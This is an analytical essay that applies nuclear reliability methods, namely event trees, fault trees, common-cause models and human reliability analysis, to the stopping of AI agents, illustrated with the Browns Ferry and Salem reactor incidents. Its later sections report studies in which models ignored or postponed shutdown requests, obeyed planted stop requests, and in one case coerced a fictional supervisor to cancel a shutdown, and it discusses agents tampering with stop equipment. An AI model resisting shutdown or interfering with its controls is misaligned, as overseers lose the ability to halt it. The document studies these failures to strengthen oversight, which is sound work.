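An end state's size can overstate how much containment would improve if its stage were perfect. Undetected incidents make up 0.200 of the total, but a perfect monitor would raise containment by only 0.150, because some of the newly detected incidents would still fail at one of the other three stages. A perfect checker would raise containment by the full 0.106 in its end state, because no stage follows it in this tree.

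The result for the stop command also depends on how the tree divides execution from verification. If the company improved its register of what agents start, so that the stop software knew about every copy, there would be no unlisted copies for the checker to miss. Together with a command that never failed, this would bring containment to 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Work on stopping agents can therefore still improve containment, but the table shows that making the command more reliable helps little while the list of copies it acts on is incomplete.

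The table also doesn't include costs. Halving the missed detections might take a new monitor and a year of work, while a better checker might take a month. For this kind of decision, Abdelghany and colleagues propose choosing a critical component, adding a backup, recalculating, and trying another component if the result isn't good enough. The company could do the same with stages and record the cost of each change.

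### Where the tree starts

Starting the tree from the page instead of the first dangerous act would leave out detection, and with it the 0.8 incidents a year that the monitor misses. The share contained would be 0.9 × 0.98 × 0.85, or 0.750, and the company could report that it contains three-quarters of its incidents, although it would still contain 2.4 a year. A company can make this mistake without meaning to, because the incidents in its records are the ones it noticed.

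### The order of the stages

The order of events in the tree determines which branches the analyst can prune and what each conditional probability means, although reordering the columns of a finished tree would not change the product of the probabilities along a path. PTC's *Event Tree Theory*, a manual for reliability software, requires chronological order for standby safety systems because whether one component operates depends on whether others have worked.

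The company can also change the actual order of events by having software stop the agent as soon as the monitor raises the alarm, then asking the engineer whether to restart it. A slow engineer could then no longer cause containment to fail. With the other illustrative numbers unchanged, the probability of containment would rise to 0.8 × 0.98 × 0.85, or about 0.666, the same as with an engineer who always acted in time.

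Stopping first would cause more unnecessary stops, which this tree does not include because it begins with a real danger. *Risk Structures* (Gleirscher, 2019), a paper on risk models for autonomous machines, distinguishes the two kinds of error using a car's airbag, which can fail to open in a crash or can open when there is no crash and startle the driver. For the agent service, a false alarm needs its own event tree, with a harmless act as the initiating event and an interrupted customer as the bad outcome. A more sensitive monitor would improve the results of the first tree but worsen those of the second.

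### One tree for each kind of incident

Real dangers also need different responses. An agent that publishes a stolen key does its damage in seconds, so a 30-minute limit for the decision would be useless. The NRC notes that the success criteria for a safety function may depend on the initiating event. It recommends grouping initiating events that need a similar response and developing an event tree for each group. The analyst can group events by timing, the safeguards involved or the effect on the operators. Alternatively, the analyst can treat every event in a group as if it were as bad as the worst one. That saves work, but a company that assumed every incident would be over in seconds would see no reason to have an on-call engineer, even though one could help with slower incidents.

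An average can hide a serious weakness even when the deadlines are the same. Suppose that agents act openly in two of the four yearly incidents and conceal what they do in the other two. The monitor misses 5% of the open incidents and 35% of the concealed ones, which averages to the illustrative 0.20. With the later stages unchanged, the company contains 71% of the open incidents and only 49% of the concealed ones. It still contains 2.4 incidents a year in total, but an analyst with a separate tree for each kind would know that the monitor needs to get better at catching concealed ones.

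The NRC wants a team of at least three people to identify the initiating events, starting with a blank sheet of paper. People who work from an existing list tend to check which entries apply to them and forget to look for what is missing. The team should also review past incidents to make sure its list includes everything that has already happened. This seems good advice for AI services, where any list of known incidents is short and new capabilities will probably add to it.

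The number of groups determines the number of trees, as a 1983 NRC manual points out. The manual also tells analysts to set a "freeze point", after which they ignore design changes until they have finished the first version of the assessment. Nuclear engineers needed this rule because plant designs changed faster than the analysis could follow. A company may change an agent service's model, tools and monitor several times while somebody is drawing the tree. The tree should therefore carry the date and the versions it describes, and the company should update it when any of these components changes.

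### The partial scram at Browns Ferry

In the NRC's glossary entry *Event tree*, every sequence ends in either safe recovery or reactor core damage. An AI shutdown can also end somewhere between success and failure.

On 28 June 1980, operators at Unit 3 of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama were shutting the reactor down to repair its feedwater system. At about 30% power they ordered a scram, which rapidly pushes all the control rods into the core to stop the chain reaction. According to the NRC's *Bulletin 80-17* (1980), 76 of the 185 rods, all on the east side, failed to go all the way in. A second scram left 59 rods partly out, a third left 47, and a fourth put them all in. According to the log in the NRC's inspection report (1980), the first scram was at 1:31 a.m. and the fourth at 1:45 a.m.

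A piston drives each rod and must push the water above it into a set of pipes that should be nearly empty. Lanik (1981), in *Summary of the AEOD Analysis and Evaluation of Browns Ferry Unit 3*, concluded that the pipes on the east side were already almost full. As a result, the pressure on the two sides of the pistons evened out and the rods stopped partway. Resetting the scram let some of the water drain, so the next attempt pushed the rods further in.

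The plant had switches meant to trigger a scram before these pipes could fill, but the switches were in a separate tank, connected to the east-side pipes by about 150 feet of narrow drain line. Water could leave the tank faster than it arrived, so the pipes could fill while the tank stayed nearly empty and the switches detected nothing.

Whether the first scram worked depends on the success criterion:

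- *The chain reaction has stopped.* The scram worked. The inspectors found no evidence that the reaction restarted, and the plant's owner estimated that the fuel on the east side was producing less than 1% of its full-power heat.
- *Every rod is fully in.* The scram failed, and so did the next two. Even the count is open to argument, because six of the 76 rods had gone far enough to have practically their full effect.
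- *The reactor has the safety margin that its operating rules require.* The scram failed, because that margin was not immediately available.

A tree with one yes-or-no branch for "scram" would have to count this event as either a success or a failure. Counting it as a success would hide a fault that might have mattered much more in a worse situation, while counting it as a failure would treat a reactor that was already shutting down as if no rod had moved.

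Lanik found that the emergency instructions also gave operators no guidance for a scram that failed partly or completely. The operators tried to drive the rods in by hand, but a system that enforces the correct rod sequence blocked them. The inspectors still judged the operators' response "most satisfactory".

Five days later the NRC told operators of similar reactors to add a partial scram to their emergency procedures. If five or more adjacent rods, or 30 or more in total, stayed out beyond a set position, operators were to switch off the recirculation pumps and insert the rods manually, or keep resetting and repeating the scram. If they also could not maintain the water level or keep the cooling pool below its temperature limit, they were to start a separate backup system that uses liquid to shut the reactor down. The procedures now gave a partial scram the definition and response that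 an analyst needs to make it a branch in an event tree.

### Branches for a partial stop

Abdelghany and colleagues allow a component in an event tree to have any finite number of states. In the running example, the end state "stopped incompletely" could usefully be split in two, because it covers both a surviving copy that still holds a working key and a copy that runs but can no longer reach anything. The second copy is contained, though the company has not shut it down.

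If the two cases are equally likely, which is another invented assumption, the verify stage has three branches: 0.85 for no missed copy, 0.075 for a missed copy without access, and 0.075 for a missed copy with access. Each of the last two paths has a probability of 0.053. Complete shutdown still happens in 0.600 of incidents, but containment rises to 0.653. A company that publishes either number should make clear which one it is.

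Browns Ferry also gives reason to doubt that a second stop command will deal with whatever the checker finds. The repeated scrams were far from independent, because they helped only when the operators let water drain in between, and the rods moved roughly in proportion to the draining time. Similarly, if a stop command fails to reach a copy because a network link is down, sending it again over the same link will fail too. A careful analyst would give the second attempt its own branch, with a probability that depends on why the first one failed.

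The operators knew they had to try again because they checked the rod positions after each scram. The blue lights on the control panel would have misled them, since a light came on for every rod when its valves opened, whether or not the rod had gone in. A checker for AI agents can fail to give a clear answer, for example if it cannot reach one of the two regions. Gleirscher's risk models allow for this by letting a state be safe, risky or not yet labelled. In an emergency, staff should assume the agent is still running in any unlabelled region.

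## Building the fault tree for a stop command that fails

In the running example, the stop command fails in 2% of the cases in which the engineer orders a stop in time. The engineer gives 4 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 2.88 such orders a year, so one fails about every 17 years. The company cannot wait that long to find out why. A fault tree lets the analyst calculate the 2% from smaller faults that happen often enough to measure, or at least to guess reasonably. As before, all the company's figures are invented.

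### From the top event to its causes

The top event needs to be defined as carefully as a success criterion. Here it is "the order to stop has no effect in time", where "in time" means within 40 minutes after the first dangerous act, the illustrative limit for the execute stage.

The stop order works by two routes. Route A ends the agent's jobs through the job controller, the program that starts and stops work on the company's machines. Route B revokes the agent's credentials and cuts its network connections. Either route alone contains the processes the company knows about, because a job that has ended cannot use its credentials, and a job with no credentials or network connection cannot reach anything outside. The top event therefore requires both routes to fail, so an AND gate connects the two failures to it.

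The analyst then looks for what could directly defeat each route. Route A fails if staff lack permission to end these particular jobs, or if the job controller does not respond. Route B fails if the credential list is out of date and a key missing from it still works. It also fails if a service the agent shares with other software stays connected, perhaps because cutting it off would disrupt other customers.

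Both routes also depend on one identity service, which checks who is giving an order before anyone can end a job or revoke a key. If it fails, neither route works. The clearest way to draw this is to take the identity service out of the two routes and put it directly under the top event.

```
Order to stop has no effect in time (illustrative)   OR
 ├─ identity service fails                           0.016
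 └─ both routes fail for reasons of their own        AND
     ├─ route A does not end the jobs                OR
     │   ├─ staff lack permission                    0.02
     │   └─ job controller does not respond          0.03
     └─ route B does not cut the agent off           OR
         ├─ credential list is out of date           0.05
         └─ a shared service stays connected         0.03
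```

An analyst could instead draw the identity service twice, once under each route, which is also correct. Route A would then fail with probability 0.065 and route B with probability 0.093. Multiplying these gives 0.006, less than a third of the right answer, because it treats one failure of the identity service as two independent failures that must both occur.

### The minimal cut sets

Working from the cut sets avoids this mistake. Of the tree's five cut sets, one is a failure of the identity service alone, and each of the other four pairs a fault in route A with a fault in route B.

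| Minimal cut set | Probability (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| identity service fails | 0.0160 |
| controller does not respond, credential list out of date | 0.0015 |
| staff lack permission, credential list out of date | 0.0010 |
| controller does not respond, shared service stays connected | 0.0009 |
| staff lack permission, shared service stays connected | 0.0006 |
| total | 0.0200 |

The four pairs sum to 0.004, and adding the identity service brings the total to 0.020, the figure in the event tree. The exact probability is 0.0198.

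The total depends heavily on the choice of top event. The company's written criterion for execution requires that no process runs and no permission works, so both routes must succeed. If the top event were "the order does not achieve everything it should", one failed route would be enough, and the probability would be about 0.138. The difference between the two totals comes from partial stops, in which the agent has lost its processes or its access but not both. The company would have a partial stop about once every three years at the illustrative rates. The event tree can treat these as contained, but somebody still has to complete the stop.

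### Which part carries the risk

*Fussell-Vesely importance* measures how much of the risk involves a basic event. It is the combined probability of the minimal cut sets that contain the event, divided by the probability of the top event. For the identity service this is 0.016 / 0.020, or 80%.

| Basic event | Probability (illustrative) | Fussell-Vesely importance | Top event if this never happened |
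|---|---|---|---|
| identity service fails | 0.016 | 80% | 0.0040 |
| credential list out of date | 0.05 | 12.5% | 0.0175 |
| job controller does not respond | 0.03 | 12% | 0.0176 |
| staff lack permission | 0.02 | 8% | 0.0184 |
| shared service stays connected | 0.03 | 7.5% | 0.0185 |

The percentages add up to 120%, because every pair counts towards two events.

The identity service is the most reliable item in the table and by far the most important. The credential list is out of date three times as often as the identity service fails, but an outdated list does no harm unless route A has also failed. Ranking the components by how often they fail would put the list first and the identity service last.

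The obvious remedy is an emergency account that works without the identity service. The identity service would then no longer be a cut set by itself, because the emergency account would also have to fail. If the account failed one time in ten, another invented figure, the pair would contribute 0.016 × 0.1 = 0.0016, and the probability of the top event would fall from 0.020 to 0.0056. This would remove nearly three-quarters of the stop command's failures, but the share of incidents the company contains would rise only from 0.600 to 0.609.

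Fussell-Vesely importance measures what the company would gain by eliminating a fault. To find how much worse things would become if a working part were unavailable, the analyst sets the probability of that part's failure to 1 and adds up the cut sets again. With the job controller down for maintenance, the top event happens whenever route B or the identity service fails, so its probability rises to 0.05 + 0.03 + 0.016 = 0.096. Dividing this by the original 0.020 gives a *risk achievement worth* of 4.8. A component that has low Fussell-Vesely importance only because it rarely fails may still be one that the company should not switch off while agents are running.

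### Failures with a shared cause

The identity service is easy to draw because it is a single named component. Other shared causes, such as a bug in both copies of a program or a mistake one engineer makes in both configuration files, have no box of their own. Jimenez-Roa and colleagues count the assumption that basic events are independent among the main limitations of fault trees.

The *beta-factor model* is a simple way to allow for shared causes that the analyst cannot list. It applies to channels of the same kind, any one of which is enough to do the job. The model assumes that a fraction β of each channel's failures comes from a cause that disables all the channels together, while the rest are independent. If each of two channels fails with probability Q, then:

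P(both fail) = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

Suppose the company installs two identical stop servers, either of which can carry out the order, and each fails 5% of the time. If the failures were independent, both would fail with probability 0.05², or 0.0025. With a β of 0.1, the probability is 0.005 + 0.045², or about 0.0070, nearly three times as high.

Adding a third identical server would reduce this only to 0.0051, whereas assuming independence would give 0.000125. No number of extra servers could bring the probability below 0.005. Making the two servers less alike works better. If different teams built and maintained them and β fell to 0.02, the probability of both failing would be 0.0034, lower than with three identical servers.

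The model is crude, since a real shared cause might disable only two of three channels, or disable them several days apart. The result also depends almost entirely on β, which may be little more than a guess. But leaving β out amounts to setting it to zero, which is almost certainly wrong.

### Salem, February 1983

On 22 February 1983, Unit 1 of the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey was starting up, at 20% power, when the water in a steam generator fell too low and the protection system signalled for a scram. Two circuit breakers in series carried the power that held up the control rods, so opening either one would have dropped the rods into the core, but neither opened. The operators, who were watching the water level fall, tripped the reactor by hand about three seconds later. On 25 February, at 12% power, both breakers failed again, and the operators tripped the reactor by hand after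 25 seconds.

The investigation of the first event missed the breaker failure and concentrated on why the operators had tripped the reactor, according to the NRC's later analysis of both events, *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*. *Salem Restart Evaluation* (Dircks, 1983) reports that the plant's owner recognised the failure only on 26 February, when questions from NRC inspectors led staff to look again at the computer printout. By then the owner had restarted the reactor with both breakers defective. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106* reports that the NRC fined the company $850,000, the largest fine the agency had imposed up to that time, and that the same fault at full power could have led to a very serious accident.

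Each breaker had two devices that could open it. The automatic signal reached only the undervoltage device, which opens the breaker when the device loses power. The manual trip worked because it also energised the second device, the shunt trip. Dircks attributes the failure of the undervoltage devices mainly to excessive wear, made worse by poor lubrication and improper maintenance. The plant had never had a preventive maintenance programme for these breakers. When staff serviced them in January 1983, after a similar breaker had failed at Unit 2, the work orders classed the job as unrelated to safety.

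A drawing of the plant would have shown two breakers, either of which was enough to shut it down, but not that the same neglect was wearing out both. A test might not have revealed the problem either, since both breakers had worked properly on 20 February, two days before they failed.

The NRC's later analysis gives a real figure for how strongly such failures are correlated. Its model normally assumes that one train of the automatic trip system fails with probability 0.0015 and that, if it does, the other fails with probability 0.19. Both therefore fail with probability 0.00028, more than a hundred times the probability if the failures were independent. In the beta-factor model, this corresponds to a β of about 0.19, almost twice the invented 0.1 for the stop servers.

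NRC's *Issue 75* summarises the changes that followed. Plants had to analyse every unplanned shutdown before restarting, keep enough data to tell whether the safety equipment had worked, and test equipment after maintenance. Plants with this kind of breaker had to connect the automatic signal to the shunt trip as well, and all plants had to test their different trip features independently. A joint test passes if either device works, so a failed device can go undetected for years.

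At a meeting of an NRC advisory committee, W. Kerr observed that the agency's task force had blamed poor maintenance and poor management, and he asked how its principal fix, adding a second scram system of a different design, addressed that problem. A plant that neglects the first system may well neglect the second too. But the manual trip at Salem succeeded because it used a different device, which had not stuck.

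Routes A and B in the running example have this kind of diversity, since ending a job and revoking a key need different software. The company should test each route separately and, after every real stop, find out which one stopped the agent. If route A fails and route B succeeds, the records will show a successful stop, and nobody will notice route A's failure without looking further. The company can miss a failed automatic stop in the same way if an engineer then ends the agent by hand.

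### Asking an agent to stop

An AI agent may affect the equipment meant to stop it, whereas a worn reactor breaker sticks regardless of what the reactor is doing. An agent could slow the job controller's response by giving it a heavy workload, and an agent with wide permissions might change the stop equipment itself, by mistake or on purpose. The basic events would then no longer be independent of the initiating event.

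The dependence is greatest when the stop is a message asking the agent to cease work, because the agent reads the message and may or may not stop. Routes A and B remove resources the agent needs, so their success doesn't depend on its agreement. A request allows an agent that complies to leave its work in good order, but including it in a fault tree requires a probability that the agent will not comply. Researchers have tried to measure how often agents fail to comply.

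Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, ran the best-known early tests in 2025. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the published study. The researchers gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and had them run a command to get each new one. Partway through, they told the model that the next use of the command would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

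Adding an instruction to comply with shutdown reduced resistance to 0% of runs for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers made clear that the model should comply even if this interrupted its task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs. Telling it that the instruction took priority over all others reduced the figure to 2%.

Thorstad, a philosopher, accepts that these results are some evidence of resistance in some situations, but he gives four reasons not to draw larger conclusions from them. Nothing harmful would have happened if the models had kept running. The study used a single task. Most of the resistance that persisted despite the instructions came from one model. Finally, a team at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them to comply by asking for the next problem as usual. The models complied even when told that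 a more capable system would replace them. Thorstad also finds the original result unsurprising, since the models had a task to complete and no reason to think that the shutdown was more important.

These are good objections to the idea that the models wanted to survive, and Thorstad's main concern is whether such tests support predictions of catastrophe. They matter less in a fault tree, because a stop request has failed if the agent keeps working, even if it does so only because its instructions were ambiguous. The DeepMind result shows that the same model can go from frequent resistance to none when somebody rewrites a few sentences. A probability of 0.9 or 0.02 in the tree would therefore have reflected the wording of the prompt as much as a property of the model.

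### ShutdownMod

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) avoids several of these problems. It cuts off the record of an agent's work at some point, inserts a request to shut down, and records what a model does next. Any such record can become a test, so the results need not rest on one artificial task.

The tests covered seven models and 150 records, 50 from each of three collections. SWE-bench Verified contains faults in real software for the agent to repair, Terminal-Bench 2 contains command-line tasks, and SWE-chat contains sessions in which developers worked with an AI assistant. Each model received six different requests at ten positions in each record, for a total of 63,000 tests. The requests included a plain "stop now", a report that a production system had failed, and a warning that the computing budget was nearly used up.

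The model could reply with a command to terminate itself, or to postpone or reject the shutdown. It could also ask for a check of the request's cryptographic signature, which would confirm that the request came from the trusted operator. Without this option, as in other tests, a model that ignores an unexpected message might be resisting shutdown or might be sensibly refusing to obey a stranger. Postponing, rejecting and carrying on with the task all counted as non-compliance.

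On average, models failed to comply in 0.8% of the tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. No model complied every time, but failure rates varied widely. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply in 0.9% of the SWE-bench tests and 11.7% of the Terminal-Bench tests, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 failed in no more than 0.3% of the tests on any collection.

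Biyani and colleagues also ran the two benchmark collections without the signature check, so the request arrived as plain text with no identified sender. In other runs without the check, they hid a request in files and query results that the agent read while working. The correct response in those runs was to continue, because text in a data file has no authority to stop the agent.

| Model | Did not comply, with signature check | Did not comply, without it | Obeyed a planted request |
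|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B (Alibaba) | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol (OpenAI) | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

All the figures in the table are for Terminal-Bench. Each model gave fewer responses without the check (300), so those percentages are less precise, and DeepSeek's two figures are too close to show a real difference. But for Fable 5, the difference between never failing to comply and failing in almost a quarter of the tests is far too large to be chance.

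In Gleirscher's terms, ignoring a genuine stop request is a *failure on demand* and obeying a planted one is a *spurious trip*. Gemini 3.1 Pro ignored few genuine requests but obeyed a planted one in 26 of 32 runs. Qwen never obeyed a planted request, but it ignored nearly half the genuine ones when it couldn't check them. A company that relied on requests would have to choose between agents that sometimes ignore genuine ones and agents that anybody can stop by leaving a message in the right file.

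Authentication is the usual way to avoid this choice, but it adds another way for the stop command to fail. In the running example, the identity service is meant to prevent spurious trips by letting only authorised staff stop an agent, but it also accounts for 80% of the failures on demand.

In SWE-chat, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after a signature check had confirmed to the model that the shutdown request was genuine. Some models said that the task came first or that they had almost finished. Kimi K3 took the budget warning as a reason to hurry, writing, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". On SWE-bench, about half of the non-compliant responses gave no reason at all. A model's stated reason may not be its real one. Some of the counted failures may also be misunderstandings, since in 18.5% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat, the model accepted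 the shutdown but chose the command for postponing it.

Most non-compliance on the two benchmarks was silent. The model issued its next command for the task. A monitor that looked only for explicit refusals would have missed these cases.

The tests measure what a model replies, but the execute stage requires more than a reply. The researchers blocked the models' commands, and a reply of "terminate" does not show that any process ended. They also gave the models no chance to prevent the request from being sent. Thorstad describes an Anthropic experiment that did, in which Claude 4 tried to coerce a fictional supervisor into cancelling a planned shutdown. In an event tree, that would threaten the decide stage. Fortune (2026) reports that University of California researchers have also seen models act to preserve one another, which would matter to a company that let one AI model shut down another.

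### Why a compliance rate is not a failure rate

Whether a request to stop fails can depend on how it is worded, so the overall Terminal-Bench figure of 3.6% is not a reliable probability of failure on demand for every such request. Engineers use a single figure for a pump even though its failure rate varies with age and conditions, but that rate does not depend on the wording of the order to start it.

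In ShutdownMod, the rate of failure to comply varied with the wording of the request, the setting and when it was made. On SWE-chat, Qwen failed to comply with 18.2% of plain requests to stop, three times its average there. Its rate on Terminal-Bench fell from 21.6% for requests near the beginning of the record to 2.9% near the end, while DeepSeek's on SWE-bench rose from 1.6% to 6.1%. Biyani and colleagues warn that the three collections also differed in their interfaces and scoring rules, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the task. Whatever the cause, no single rate can be applied to a new service, and a model update could change all of these rates.

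The tree also needs a different probability from the one the tests measure, because the tested agents were doing ordinary programming for a user, while an agent that somebody orders to stop will already have started to do something dangerous. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that agents with harmful goals of their own might resist more.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Two other AI models scored how much each conversation looked like a test. The SWE-chat conversations, with the shutdown request included, averaged 0.79 out of 1, close to the 0.81 for real conversations, while both benchmarks averaged about 0.95 or higher. Tests built from developers' own sessions therefore look reasonably lifelike to an outside judge, but these scores do not measure whether the tested model recognised them as tests.

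Failures to comply are also likely to have a shared cause. If a company asks 100 copies of one model to stop, their responses will not be independent, because whatever leads one copy to treat the request as suspicious may lead the others to do the same. For copies working on similar tasks, β could be close to 1.

For the same reason, the analyst can credit a request with little added protection. If the company added one as a third route, to be used when routes A and B had both failed, multiplying 0.020 by 0.036 would give 0.0007, an apparent improvement of almost thirty times. The multiplication is valid only if an agent is as likely to comply when the other routes have failed as it is in general. If those routes failed because the agent interfered with them, there is little reason to expect it to comply with a request.

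The safety analysis at Salem suggests a way to handle this. Dircks explains that the plant had the shunt trip for manual use, but its safety analysis gave no credit for it. The company can likewise ask its agents to stop but enter the probability that they refuse as 1. The 0.020 in the running example already excludes any benefit from compliance, since neither of its routes depends on a request.

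The analyst can extend this to every part of the stop that an agent can influence by checking, for each basic event, whether any agent has the access to cause it, and setting the event's probability to 1 if so. If an agent could alter the credential list, route B would be certain to fail and the probability of the top event would rise from 0.020 to 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.016 = 0.066. If an agent could disable the identity service, the top event would be certain. These figures are upper bounds, because an agent with the access to do something will often not do it, but the company can calculate them without guessing what an agent wants. The company can also use them to rank repairs, and should begin by making sure that no agent has any control over the identity service.

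## Will people decide to stop in time?

In the running example, nobody gives the stop command in time in 10% of the incidents that the monitor detects. When somebody does give it, it fails 2% of the time. Both figures are illustrative. An engineer paged at three in the morning has to wake up, believe the alarm, and accept that the stop will interrupt a customer's work, perhaps for nothing. An analyst can test a stop server a thousand times in an afternoon but cannot test the engineer's response that way. *Human reliability analysis* provides methods for estimating how likely people are to omit a required action, delay it or do it incorrectly.

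### Base rates and multipliers

Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann completed in 1983, describes the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). The analyst breaks a job into small steps, such as reading a gauge or choosing a switch, and looks up a base error rate for each. The analyst then adjusts each rate for conditions that affect it, such as stress or lack of practice, and combines the steps in a tree. The handbook was also meant to help people find and improve equipment, procedures and policies that make mistakes more likely.

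SPAR-H, a method the NRC published in 2005, is quicker to use. The analyst starts with an error rate of 0.01 for a diagnosis or 0.001 for an action and multiplies it by factors for eight conditions: available time, stress, complexity, training and experience, procedures, equipment design, fitness for duty and working practices. For a diagnosis, high complexity multiplies the error rate by 5, high stress by 2 and little training by 10. Extra time divides it by 10.

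Deciding whether a page is genuine counts as a diagnosis. The table applies SPAR-H's factors to an invented on-call engineer.

| Conditions | Combined multiplier | Chance of misjudging a real alarm (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing adverse | 1 | 0.01 |
| highly complex case | 5 | 0.05 |
| highly complex case, high stress | 10 | 0.10 |
| highly complex case, high stress, little training | 100 | 0.50 |

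Simple multiplication would make the last figure 1.00. When three or more conditions are adverse, SPAR-H uses a formula that keeps the probability below 1, where M is the combined multiplier:

P = 0.01M / (0.01(M − 1) + 1)

The comparison between rows is more useful than any single figure. Under these assumptions, training the engineer would cut the errors by four-fifths.

Boring and Blackman, of Idaho National Laboratory, call SPAR-H reliable and easy to use but describe gaps in its source documents. SPAR-H's numbers were developed for nuclear plant operators and may not fit an engineer who has to judge what an AI agent is doing.

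A newer method from the NRC, IDHEAS-ECA, divides a human action into detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams. This suits the decide stage, because an engineer might fail there in ways that need different fixes. A louder phone would keep the engineer from sleeping through the page, but not from misreading the log, hesitating after understanding it, or waiting for another team to reply.

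### Adding a second person

A company might ask a second engineer to confirm every decision to dismiss an alarm. If, for example, each engineer wrongly dismisses 5% of real alarms and their mistakes are independent, both will dismiss the same real alarm only 0.25% of the time. But the second engineer may repeat the first one's mistake because they are looking at the same misleading screen, or because they trust a colleague who has already called the alarm false.

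THERP has five levels of *dependence* between one person's error and the next. In the table, N is the second person's usual error rate, set to 0.05 for illustration.

| Dependence | Second error, given the first | With N = 0.05 | Both err |
|---|---|---|---|
| zero | N | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 0.098 | 0.005 |
| moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 0.186 | 0.009 |
| high | (1 + N) / 2 | 0.525 | 0.026 |
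| complete | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |

When dependence is high, the second engineer catches slightly fewer than half of the first engineer's mistakes. The company could reduce the dependence by showing the second engineer the raw log before the first one's opinion, though a second review takes time.

The equations look more precise than they are. Swain and Guttmann's handbook did not document a technical basis for the constants, and it recommended revising them as data became available. Analysts have mostly kept using the original values.

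### How long the decision takes

Analysts use a *time-reliability curve* to assess whether a correct decision will come soon enough, because an error rate does not measure timing. The curve gives the chance that people have still not responded after a given time.

Suppose that the engineer's response time, from the page to the stop order, follows a lognormal distribution with a median of 20 minutes and a sigma of 0.8. These figures are illustrative. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, so no response takes less than zero minutes, but a few take very long. Sigma sets the spread. Here about two-thirds of responses take between 9 and 45 minutes. If t is the time available in minutes, the share of orders that come too late is:

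P(late) = 1 − Φ(ln(t / 20) / 0.8)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the value in brackets. If the page goes out at minute 4 of the illustrative hour, 56 minutes remain. Then ln(56 / 20) / 0.8 is 1.29, and 10% of orders come too late, as in the event tree. If the page goes out at minute 30, 31% come too late and the share of contained incidents falls from 0.60 to 0.46.

| Page goes out at | Time available | Orders too late (illustrative) | Share contained (illustrative) |
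|---|---|---|---|
| minute 4 | 56 minutes | 10% | 0.60 |
| minute 10 | 50 minutes | 13% | 0.58 |
| minute 20 | 40 minutes | 19% | 0.54 |
| minute 30 | 30 minutes | 31% | 0.46 |
| minute 40 | 20 minutes | 50% | 0.33 |
| minute 50 | 10 minutes | 81% | 0.13 |

Each further delay makes more orders late than the one before, until most orders are already late. Under the company's own success criterion, any page after minute 10 would be a missed detection, but the table counts it as a detection to show how the delay affects the decision. A company that recorded only whether the monitor had caught an incident would blame the engineer for many of these failures.

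For a given sigma, the result depends only on the ratio of the time available to the median response time, so doubling the time available helps as much as halving the median. With a page at minute 30, an engineer with a median of 10 minutes would be late only 8% of the time. Reducing the spread to a sigma of 0.4, with the median still 20 minutes, would lower the late share for that page from 31% to 16%. A backup who gets the page when the first engineer doesn't answer would mainly shorten the slowest responses.

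The calculation also assumes that a stop takes effect as soon as someone orders it, which gives the engineer the whole hour to give the order. The success criteria require the order by minute 30. With that deadline, 37% of orders would be late even with a page at minute 4, and only 42% of incidents would be contained. The figures below are optimistic because they keep the end of the hour as the deadline.

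### Dismissing a real alarm

The curve covers an engineer who orders the stop sooner or later. An engineer may also examine a real alarm, decide that it is false and go back to bed. If this happens with 5% of real alarms, as in the second row of the SPAR-H table, the share of contained incidents becomes:

0.80 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.85 ≈ 0.57

Paging the engineer earlier would prevent these failures only if the engineer used the extra time to look more closely. Engineers can also dismiss an alert after investigating it properly. OpenAI reports that this happened with an alert on 27 June 2026, after which on-call staff advised against stopping a test.

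False alarms make wrong dismissals more likely. Suppose, again for illustration, that the monitor sends 200 false pages a year. It also sends 3.2 real ones, because it detects 80% of the four incidents. An engineer who dismissed every page unread would be right more than 98% of the time. Months could pass between real pages, which would reinforce the habit of dismissing pages.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law article on the power to halt dangerous systems, draws on research into how human oversight fails. People become less vigilant when they watch a process that rarely needs action. They also tend to defer to a machine when it is wrong, or to overrule it when it is right. An engineer might dismiss a real alarm because the agent gave a plausible explanation of what it was doing, or because the monitor had raised too many false alarms.

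### Why people leave the button alone

People may not stop a machine even when the danger is plain. Shortly before 5 a.m. on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. According to Perez, riders passed him for more than twenty minutes and nobody pressed the marked stop button. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and McCluskey died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman that July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes.

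In the first accident, a working button, a visible danger and permission to act were not enough to make people stop in time. Two accidents are too few to show that the campaign caused the difference between them.

Most AI incidents are less clear than an emergency on an escalator, where anyone can see the danger and anyone may press the button. Perez separates four questions that any stop raises: what people can stop, who may stop it, what evidence justifies stopping, and whose knowledge counts. In an AI service, the developer, the customer and the data-centre operator may each know part of what is happening and be able to stop only part of it.

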